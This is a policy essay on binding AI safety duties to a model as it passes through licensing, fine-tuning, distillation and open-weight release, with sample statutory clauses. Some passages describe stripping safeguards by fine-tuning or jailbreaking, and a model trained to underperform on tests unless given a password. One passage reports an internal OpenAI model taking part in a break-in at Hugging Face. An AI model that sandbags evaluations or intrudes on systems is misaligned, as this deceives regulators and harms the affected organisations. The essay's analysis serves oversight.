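The third rule is a statutory duty as well as a contractual one. The Act lets the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers seek penalties from a provider that breaks the rules, and a court order against a licensee that keeps using the system. A licensor therefore can't waive the requirement just to keep a customer happy.

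A similar law for M could require A's licence to include its four undertakings, and require A to revoke D's licence if D removed the safeguards. It would work best while A knew who its licensees were. California's wording has two weaknesses for a rule meant to follow a model. The licensee's duty to stop begins only after the provider revokes the licence, so a provider can delay it by avoiding learning of violations. The quoted rules also do not clearly cover a customer who gets the system from one of the provider's licensees. F, who may have no licence at all, would be even harder to cover.

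Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes to prohibit harmful uses directly instead of relying on companies' terms. That is safer, because a statutory duty would still apply if a court decided that copyright doesn't protect weights or that F never accepted the licence. Mandatory licence terms would still be useful for telling D what the law requires and obliging D to tell its own customers. A regulator could also use D's signed acceptance to show that D knew about the duties.

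The statute should therefore impose the safety duties on anyone who holds or runs M, and require the licence to repeat them. The regulator should be able to act against D or its customer without waiting for A to revoke a licence. A could keep its own right to sue, since it may notice a breach first.

A state legislature would also have to avoid a conflict with federal copyright law. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a federal appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode a Louisiana law that expressly allowed software licences to ban decompiling, and it refused to enforce such a ban. A state law that backed A's general power to forbid copying or competing models could be overridden for the same reason. A law that required working safeguards and incident reports would be safer, because it would regulate dangerous conduct and leave the right to copy M to federal law.

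## Enforcing obligations after the weights are public

When B publishes M's weights, A can no longer keep most of its promises. It can't guard weights that anyone can download, and the filters on its servers protect only people who still use A's own service. The published weights retain the refusals that A trained into M, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can bypass such safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it (prompting it in ways that defeat them). A can keep testing its own copy of M, but not the versions other people make. It will probably learn of most serious incidents from the news.

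Someone who downloads a model's public weights can't take over all of the developer's duties. A company that hosts the model can monitor thousands of customers and block the few who ask for help with malware. But someone who runs the model on their own machine is its only user, so a duty to monitor would require them to report themselves.

There are also far too many versions to inspect one by one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A week later Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, counted more than 500 derivatives on the site, which together had about five times as many downloads as the original. By September 2025 Alibaba had reported more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen family of models. Inspecting each of those for five minutes would take one person about seven years of full-time work, and would still miss any versions kept private.

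A regulator has to look for chokepoints, the places that many copies or users pass through. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of safety obligations. The main candidates are the decision to release, the repositories that distribute weights, the companies that run models for others, and the large businesses that build products on them.

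### The decision to release

Before release, a known company holds M and can test it and still decide not to release it. A rule can require that company to test M for dangerous capabilities, then fine-tune away its safeguards and test it again. The second test matters because someone is likely to remove the safeguards once the weights are public. OpenAI did something similar before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the fine-tuned model did worse overall than its closed model o3.

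The duty has to bind whoever decides to publish the weights. B makes that decision for M, so a rule that applies only to the company that trained M might not cover it.

It is harder to say when a government should block a release. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, would require clear evidence of two things:

1. Releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use.
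2. Blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger, and would not merely shift access to another country or another way of distributing the model.

Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this threshold, but he thought one eventually would. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently.

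It is sensible to require clear evidence before banning a model, but that evidence is not available until someone tests the model. Even a government that expects to block few releases therefore needs to require testing.

The test should also specify whether a delay counts as a meaningful reduction in danger. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Holding back M might therefore delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months. That delay could help a lot if software companies used it to find and fix the flaws that M would help attackers exploit. It would help less against a biological weapon, because a new vaccine or better outbreak monitoring may take years to put in place.

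A rule about release misses weights that are already public, weights that a thief publishes, and dangers that researchers discover later.

### Repositories, hosting companies and large deployers

A repository such as Hugging Face can remove B's download page or require people to identify themselves before they download the file. Buytaert adds that repositories control what they display about a model's origin and which security checks they run on uploaded files.

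A legislature could also require repositories to look for renamed copies of a listed model. A set of Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints covering every repository on Hugging Face would take up about 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. But if the test wrongly flagged one unrelated model in 10,000, it would produce about 290 false matches across the site. Repositories should therefore ask the uploader about a match before removing the model.

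Repositories can't retrieve copies of M that people have already downloaded, or stop people from sharing it directly or through a site in another country.

Companies that run models for others have more continuing control. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that they may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. They can see how customers create accounts and pay, whether they hide behind proxies, and what patterns appear in their queries. Stout's main example is a developer defending its own model against distillation, but a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can see much the same information.

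They may still struggle to recognize misuse when they see it. Stout recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily reach, so Anthropic had to notice what the accounts had in common.

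Hosting companies also differ in what they can see. An inference company, which loads a model onto its own servers and sells the answers, knows which model it is running and handles every question. A cloud company that rents out whole machines may not know which model a customer is running or what it is being asked. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs, but it never finalized the rule. Even if finalized, the rule would have required reports only about training, not about someone running a finished copy of M.

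The duties should differ accordingly. The law could require an inference company to maintain working safeguards on M and report serious misuse, and require a company that rents out machines to identify its largest customers and act on credible warnings. This would cover a good deal of commercial use, even of free models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away and selling the services and equipment around them. Where that strategy succeeds, many users of a free model will be paying customers of a company that a regulator can find.

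Large deployers, such as D, decide what the finished product can do. According to Buytaert, this includes which data and tools it can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and which records it keeps. These limits can work even if M's own refusals fail. If D has not given its assistant permission to delete a database, a user who jailbreaks M still can't make the assistant delete it.

Seekr, a software company that sells tools for documenting AI decisions, expects such duties to arrive through contracts, as it explains in *The Rules Always Arrive Late* (2026). In the early 2000s the payment-card companies wrote their own security standard. It never became federal law, but businesses' contracts required them to follow it. Seekr thinks federal purchasing rules could do the same for AI by requiring suppliers to the US government to document the models they use.

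That could work well for companies that want to keep their customers, but not for a small group running M on its own server. A regulator would probably have to find such a group through ordinary investigation.

### How existing and proposed laws treat published models

The EU AI Act partially exempts open-source models. If a provider publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The licence must let people use, change and share the model, so a research-only licence doesn't qualify.

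The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Training M took twenty times the compute at which the EU presumes such risk, so A would normally still have to assess risks and report serious incidents after publication. But the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, ends the commitment to secure a model's weights once they are public, since securing them would then achieve little.

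California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. The shutdown would have applied to the training run, the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. Companies operating large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A cluster operator could therefore have had to stop a very large user of a model with public weights, even though the developer had no control over that user's copy.

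### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give shutdown duties to the companies running a model. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as a bill about developers. But the text covers an organization only if it does all of the following:

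- operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, or a product that incorporates such a system
- offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar
- earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million in revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. It would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including deliberate interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to act. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

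None of these conditions depends on who trained the model. If C earned $600 million from hosting M, the bill would cover it even if it had only downloaded the weights. In this respect the bill comes closer than California's SB 53 to attaching obligations to the model. But A would have no duties under the bill if it had trained M and sold no access to it.

The revenue test can also exempt every company that hosts a widely used model. If five unrelated companies each earned $200 million a year from hosting M, none would have to be able to switch it off, even though together they earned $1 billion. F would be outside the bill for the same reason, and a separate exemption covers organizations that run or offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Seekr points out that a shutdown order would also not reach weights already in circulation or services hosted abroad.

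The bill would require Homeland Security to update the definitions every year and consider, among other things, "the manner in which the model weights" are made available. An official could use that power to lower the revenue threshold for companies hosting open-weight models, or to exempt them. Congress would do better to decide this itself, because the decision determines whether the law covers M after its weights are published.

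After an incident, the bill lets the Secretary give an order to "the covered entity at issue". If F's copy of M causes a disaster, it is unclear whether C is also "at issue" because it runs an identical copy. An easy fix would be to let the Secretary name a model and bind every covered company that runs it, much as an airworthiness directive applies to every aircraft of the same design.

### The SAFE AI Act

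On November 19, 2026, three House members from both parties published an outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks for the leading developers. The bill would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the bill's text.

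An emergency power to stop a model is useful only if the law names someone who can stop it. Once the model's weights are public, the law needs to name hosts and deployers as well as the developer.

The sponsors will also have to decide how far a developer is liable for versions that others fine-tune. Open-source developers have good reason to fear broad liability. If A were liable for every harmful version of M, its survival would depend on the conduct of strangers, and it would probably never publish a model again. But if A had no liability, it could publish M knowing that a few hours of fine-tuning would make it give advice on weapons. A fair compromise would hold A responsible for changes that it could have foreseen and tested before release, such as the removal of M's safeguards through brief fine-tuning, but not for extensive retraining on D's secret data.

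### Whether duties should depend on knowledge and control

Supporters of restriction argue that publishing a dangerous model shifts the risk to people who can't manage it. If F uses M to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital had no say in the release and cannot turn M off. It may have a much smaller security team than A, which decided what safeguards M would have. B may have gained customers and a good reputation by publishing M.

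This argument doesn't require a ban on all open-weight models. Buytaert reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Tech Policy Press published an article arguing that the US government's AI risk review should include open-weight models. The article attributes their exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group.

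In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter defending open-weight models. According to Slater's (2026) summary in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, they argued that these models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. They asked governments to address real risks with targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions.

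Seekr, which signed the letter, gives an example of how open-weight models can benefit security. In July 2026, a security team responding to a live intrusion first tried closed AI tools, but they refused to process the attackers' files. The team then contained the intrusion using an open-weight model on its own machines. A rule that kept every such model off the internet would have taken that option away.

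Slater argues that a person's duties should match what they know and control. The main example is a 2025 California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. This suited Apple and Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and these versions may not have user accounts. Legislators revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients copy, change and redistribute it. Slater points out that the rules could still apply where companies had the means to carry them out.

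The principle is right, but that exemption would be a poor template for M. If a Linux project doesn't check ages, another company may be able to check them. If B publishes M without testing it, nobody later in the chain can undo the release, and few can do the testing that A could have done.

The principle also shouldn't let A and B escape their duties by giving up control. They had plenty of control until B published M, so a rule should judge them by what they knew and could do on that day. It should judge C, D and F by what they can do with their own copies. Buytaert accepts much of this, since he would make developers responsible for testing and for deciding whether to release.

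### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that requires permission to publish weights may conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are particularly suspicious of a "prior restraint", which stops someone from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still analyse limits on open release as a prior restraint, so a government might not win just by arguing that weights are not speech.

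The closest precedent is a challenge that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought in the 1990s against American rules requiring a licence to publish encryption source code online. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. The majority had stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. People don't read a model's weights that way, which makes B's claim weaker than Bernstein's. But B could argue that researchers study weights and that publishing them contributes to a scientific debate.

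*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film from being shown, and prove its case there.

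A licensing rule for M could follow the same pattern. The regulator might have 30 days to decide after receiving A's test results, and would then need a court order to keep B from publishing. The law should name a narrow danger, such as substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, so that officials could not block a model because they disliked its answers about politics. An understaffed regulator might miss the deadline, however, and B could not undo the release if the regulator found the danger a week later.

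Duties on hosts are easier to defend than limits on publication. If the law requires C to keep safeguards on a commercial service, B can still publish M and researchers can still study it. Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance in court.

### Models released abroad

American rules on release would not cover many of the most capable open-weight models. Hedlin's examples, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, are all Chinese. If the United States had blocked M while an equally dangerous Chinese model was available, F could have downloaded that one instead. EU rules cover foreign companies that put models on the European market, but the EU may struggle to collect fines from a company with no assets there.

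Kimi K3 also raises the question of whether a foreign company can publish abilities an American company has kept private. Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026. Stout says that six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. If Kratsios meant Fable 5, the public had been able to use it for less than three weeks before K3 appeared, because Anthropic had switched it off during the June export control. Seekr notes that independent researchers questioned whether the timeline was possible. If the accusation is correct, some of Fable 5's abilities are now in a file anyone can download, although Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic.

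The US government has few ways to stop Americans from downloading published model weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what companies may export to a listed organization. Stout explains that the list doesn't stop Americans from downloading a model the organization has published. The main American sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and so would anyone challenging a ban on K3.

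Export controls on America's own open-weight models would not solve this problem. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) goes further, arguing that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

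Duties on hosts and deployers work better here. If C runs K3 in Ohio, American law can bind C just as it would if C ran M. But Moonshot may not give American regulators its test results, and C may be unable to run the tests itself. A government institute could test each major open-weight model when it appears, publish the results and list the safeguards that hosts must add. The UK's AI Security Institute already measures how well these models can hack.

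China may also decide to limit releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China held back its most dangerous models, critics would find it harder to dismiss an American restriction as merely moving the same downloads to another country.

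### Protections that stay in the weights

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before release by removing certain material from its training data. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse questions it could answer, and fine-tuning can undo those refusals. If M never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, F would have to teach it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, far more than models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering added less than 1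 percent to the training compute.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. The method worked better on larger models. For the largest ones they trained, reaching a given level of performance on medical text would have taken about 7,000 times as much compute with the filtering as without it.

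These results are encouraging, but they come from models much smaller than M. The 300 million tokens in the first experiment were also less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. Withstanding that much training might be enough to stop an amateur with little money, but probably not a company that could retrain a model as heavily as Cursor did for Composer 2. Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, so F might get around the protection by connecting M to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers.

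Filtering training data is least promising against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. In biology, the dangerous material is easier to separate, so a rule could require A to filter it out of M's training data before B may publish the weights. F's copy would then include the protection even if F had never heard of A or agreed to anything. A could keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted researchers who need the missing knowledge.

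## Writing the rule and testing it against evasion

Only A can filter M's training data, and only the company running a copy of M can switch that copy off. A rule that uses both scopes should therefore assign each duty to whoever can perform it, even after M changes hands. It should also add company-wide duties for the largest developers.

### Who can perform each duty

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides duties according to control over the model, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the model and capability to prevent the harm. Control and foresight are the most useful for M, because a regulator can check who trained it and who has a copy. Benefit is less useful, because a hobbyist who earns nothing from M can still leave its weights unguarded.

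The table shows whether each party has the information and control to perform six common duties. The deployer is whoever runs a copy, such as C or F.

| Duty | Developer | Modifier | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training records | Has them for M | Has them only for its own training | Has none |
| Capability tests | Can test M before anyone else receives it | Can test its own version and compare it with M | Can test the finished product, but rarely has the skills to test for help with weapons |
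| Weight security | Can guard its own copies | Can guard its own copies | Can guard any copies it holds |
| Misuse monitoring | Can watch only its own service | Can watch only its own service | Can watch its customers, if it has any |
| Incident reports | Knows what happens on its own service | Knows what its customers report | Usually learns of an incident first |
| Shutdown | Can stop its own copies | Can stop its own copies | Can stop the copies it runs |

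Guarding, monitoring and shutting down a copy all depend on who has it, so a rule can put these duties on every holder for its own copies. Only the company that trained the model has the training records, so the duty to keep them should fall on that company. C should report incidents to both A and the regulator, because C may be the first to learn that M has helped an attacker but not know why, while A can check whether every other copy has the same fault.

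The EU principle that a modifier documents only its own changes works well for records but less well for tests, because a small change can expose a danger already in the model. If D removes M's refusals, D adds no knowledge of pathogens, but the modified model will now output what M learned about them from A's training data. D should therefore document only its own change but test the whole modified model for any serious danger the change could affect.

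Hacker and Holweg suggest a way to decide who is at fault when a modified model does something harmful. If A has kept an unmodified copy of M, an investigator can give the same request to that copy and to D's modified version. If the copy refuses and D's version complies, the fault probably lies in D's change. A rule should require A to keep the copy for as long as anyone is known to be using a derivative of M. That result shouldn't fully excuse A, though, because A may have released M with safeguards that anyone could remove in an afternoon.

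Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that when D's change is too small to make D a provider, neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must keep the modified version compliant. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't oblige D to tell A anything about the modified version. Orrick recommends that A address this by contract. A statute could solve the problem more reliably by requiring D to describe its change to A and the regulator.

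### Sample clauses for a statute

The following clauses would extend duties to later holders of M and add a few for large developers. A real statute would need definitions of "safeguards" and "serious incident", and a list of the dangers that holders must test for.

1. A covered model is any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, any model that the regulator has tested and listed by name, and every derivative of either.
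2. A derivative is a model made from a covered model's weights by any method, however little computing power the method uses. A model is also a derivative if its developer deliberately collected a covered model's outputs and used them to reproduce that model's abilities.
3. Anyone who holds a covered model's weights must guard them. Anyone who runs a covered model must maintain working safeguards, watch for misuse by customers, report serious incidents and stop running the model if the regulator orders it. Anyone who changes a covered model or its safeguards must test the result for the listed dangers before using it outside a test environment.
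4. No one may transfer a covered model's weights until the recipient has accepted these duties in writing and received the records and test results it needs to perform them. The duties bind every holder, including one who has accepted nothing.
5. The transferor must notify the regulator 30 days before the transfer, naming the recipient, the model and the model's parents.
6. A transferor who knew that the recipient could not perform these duties, or would have known after a reasonable check, is liable together with the recipient for harm that results from the recipient's failure.
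7. No one may publish a covered model's weights without the regulator's permission.
8. A developer that, with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research must also protect its training methods, vet staff who have access to them, and report twice a year on the risks of every model it is training, storing or running.

The second sentence of the fourth clause matters more than the first because neither a thief nor F signs anything. D's signature is still useful as proof that D knew the rules, and requiring one gives A a reason to refuse a buyer who won't sign. Orrick's list of contract terms would make a good annex to the acceptance. It covers prompt reports of modifications, a right for A to audit D, limits on what D may change, and repayment of any fine that D causes A to pay. As under Superfund, such terms should settle who reimburses whom without releasing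 anyone from liability to the public.

Written acceptance would be awkward for ordinary hosting, because a cloud company constantly receives and deletes copies. The regulator could let C accept the duties once for every covered model it hosts and report its copies in batches. Publication needs its own clause because nobody can collect signatures from everyone who downloads a file. In the United States, the permission to publish would also need the deadlines and court review that the First Amendment probably requires.

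The liability clause resembles an American doctrine called negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk can be liable for the crash. Suppose A sells M for $40 million to a firm with twelve employees and no security staff, and a criminal group steals the weights three months later. A could have learned with one telephone call that the firm could not guard M, so A would share the liability. But if A sold M to a well-defended company that dismissed its security team two years later, A would not be liable, because the buyer was capable of guarding M at the time of the sale.

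Without such a limit, the clause would make A liable for what every later holder does, and A would probably never sell. A drafter could make the limit clearer by letting A rely on a recent independent audit of the buyer, unless A had reason to think the audit was wrong.

### How companies word the scope of their own frameworks

A company could adopt much the same clauses voluntarily. The current frameworks of the leading developers do not go that far.

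Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing regular reports on "the risks of Anthropic's models and actions". The reports cover every model it has publicly deployed and some that it uses only internally, such as any that do large-scale research without supervision. The main text has no clause that would bind an affiliate, a buyer or someone who modified a Claude model. The closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. An officer could use that review to stop a careless sale, but the policy doesn't state what a buyer would have to promise.

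OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as defined in California law and general-purpose models with systemic risk as defined in EU law. It applies its risk processes to those that OpenAI has deployed "externally, and in some cases internally". If OpenAI sold a model's weights, the buyer's use of them would not be a deployment by OpenAI. OpenAI also has a voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't depend on a compute threshold and requires safeguards for "covered systems" that reach a high level of dangerous capability.

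The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties protections to the capability levels a model reaches. A capability test is a sensible trigger for a rule that follows the model, because selling a model doesn't change what it can do. But a framework like this is still a company's promise about its own conduct.

A rule whose scope depends on deployment can also miss models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, recounts that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš argues that the EU AI Act may cover such unreleased models. The sample statute avoids the question by attaching duties to holding or running a model.

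A company that wanted its promises to follow M could add this to its framework:

1. This framework applies to every covered model that we or our affiliates hold or run, and to every derivative of one.
2. We will not transfer a covered model's weights, even to an affiliate, unless the recipient agrees in writing to meet this framework's duties and to require the same of anyone to whom it passes the weights.
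3. The agreement will let a named independent body enforce those duties against the recipient and against us.
4. We will notify the regulator 30 days before any transfer, and will share responsibility for harm if we should have known that the recipient was incapable.
5. We will not weaken these clauses for any model we have already trained.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has released a public-domain template for a company safety framework. The template draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and includes sample wording and blank sections (METR, 2025). A transfer clause in such a template might spread faster than one a single company wrote for itself.

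### Who could enforce the company's version

Usually, only the company that wrote a voluntary framework can enforce it. Employees can complain and journalists can embarrass the company, but a person harmed by D's version of M would rarely have a claim based on A's policy.

Under California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer breaks the framework it publishes under the Act. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The Attorney General could therefore try to enforce a transfer clause in the Frontier Compliance Framework, but perhaps not one in the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its California framework, so the Attorney General could try to enforce a clause there too.

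Even then, the penalty is small compared with what a leading model might sell for. If A broke its clause to sell M for $3 billion, a single $1 million fine would be 0.03 percent of the price. The contract with the buyer enforces the obligation better, as long as it names another body that can sue if A won't sue or is bankrupt.

The company can also change its policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The policy gives the Trust no veto over changes. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It published version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and four revisions by July 8, or about one every five weeks. Version 3.4 was still the newest version listed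 by Anthropic on December 2.

A policy about fast-changing technology should change, so frequent revision isn't a sign of bad faith. But the February rewrite was substantial. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise its policy, although people easily got the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

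GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about such limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

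A transfer clause is nearly useless if A can easily amend it. A could delete the clause and sell M the same day. SB 53 would require A to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the buyer would have the weights by then. The fifth sample clause for companies is meant to prevent this, but A could amend that too. The commitment would be hard to withdraw only if A made it to someone else. For example, A could sign a contract with an independent trustee that bars A from transferring M without the buyer's acceptance or changing the contract without the trustee's consent. Few companies will volunteer for that, which is a good reason to put the transfer clauses in a statute and use company frameworks for the details of testing and security.

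### Ways to comply with the letter of a rule

*Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, in which a company obeys a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The paper sorts the likely tactics under the EU AI Act into three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the Act altogether, claim an exemption, or accept that the Act applies but get itself or its model into a category with lighter duties.

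The paper's historical example of the first tier comes from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers instead used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, producing seeds that had similar qualities but fell outside the legal definition. An AI company might run its system abroad and have a person there read the output and make the final decision, then argue that Europeans receive a human decision rather than an AI system's output. It might also place servers or training runs in another country.

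A company could also exploit the exemptions by describing commercial work as scientific research, or by releasing a model under an open licence while leaving out the parts that make it usable. In the third tier, it could distil a model that stays below the compute threshold, spread training over so many machines that nobody can measure the total, or report only the tests on which the model does badly. It could also train the model to underperform unless the user supplies a password, which the paper compares to the devices that Volkswagen installed in its cars to reduce emissions during tests.

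Most of these tactics are predictions. The paper acknowledges that there is little documented avoidance of the AI Act so far, and courts may reject some of the arguments. But companies have a financial reason to look for a cheap way to obey only the wording of the Act. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17 percent to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue.

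An upstream developer can also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe. Suppose A licenses M to D on the express condition that nobody use it in the EU, and D builds M into a product and sells it there anyway. The Commission's guidelines treat D as M's provider if A excluded the EU market clearly and unequivocally. The obligation then moves to D, which may know almost nothing about how A trained M. A has no European duty to tell it, and could still profit from the licence fees. The sample statute would require A to hand over, with the weights, the records D needs to document the training, and a disclaimer would not release A from that duty.

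The taxonomy also exposes weaknesses in the sample clauses. D might change M's standing instructions instead of its weights, so the testing duty covers any change to M or its safeguards. E might claim that its distilled model can't help with weapons and ask the regulator to exempt it. If E could choose the tests, it would choose ones its model failed. An independent tester should choose the tests instead, and should fine-tune the model during testing to draw out any ability that E had hidden. If legislators add an exemption for research, it should excuse scientists from some paperwork but not from guarding the weights.

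### Three designs against seven routes

The table compares three designs. The entity-only design imposes the company-wide duties in the last sample clause, counts affiliates together, and requires the company to assess any release beforehand. The model-only design contains all the other clauses, and the third design combines the first two.

| Route | Entity only | Model only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
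| A moves M to its affiliate B | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A sells M to a small firm | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A licenses M to a foreign host that sells access to customers at home | Missed | Partly caught | Partly caught |
| D fine-tunes M with very little compute | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| E distils M | Missed | Partly caught | Partly caught |
| A start-up retrains M from A's recipe | Partly caught, because A must guard the recipe | Caught if the new model passes 10^26 FLOP or the regulator lists it | Caught on the same terms, and A must guard the recipe |
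| B publishes M's weights | Partly caught, before release only | Partly caught | Partly caught |

Suppose an engineer leaves A with its code, data and training settings, and a start-up uses them to train a new model from different random weights. The new model may behave almost exactly like M, but it isn't a derivative, and a comparison of the weights would show no relationship. The model-only design still covers it, because training it takes the same compute as M, 2×10^26 FLOP, which makes it a covered model in its own right. If the run cost $240 million, as M did in the earlier example, the start-up would stay well below the $1 billion spending line.

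If the start-up improved the recipe so that it needed only 8×10^25 FLOP, the resulting model would fall below the compute threshold too. The regulator would then have to find the model, test it and list it by name. An order that named only M, like the American letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would miss both versions of the start-up's model. A's duty to guard its recipe is therefore worth having even in a rule that otherwise applies to models.

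Moving to an affiliate is the only evasion that the entity-only design fully catches, because the clause counts affiliates together. The design misses the foreign host, which is unrelated to A and may do no research of its own.

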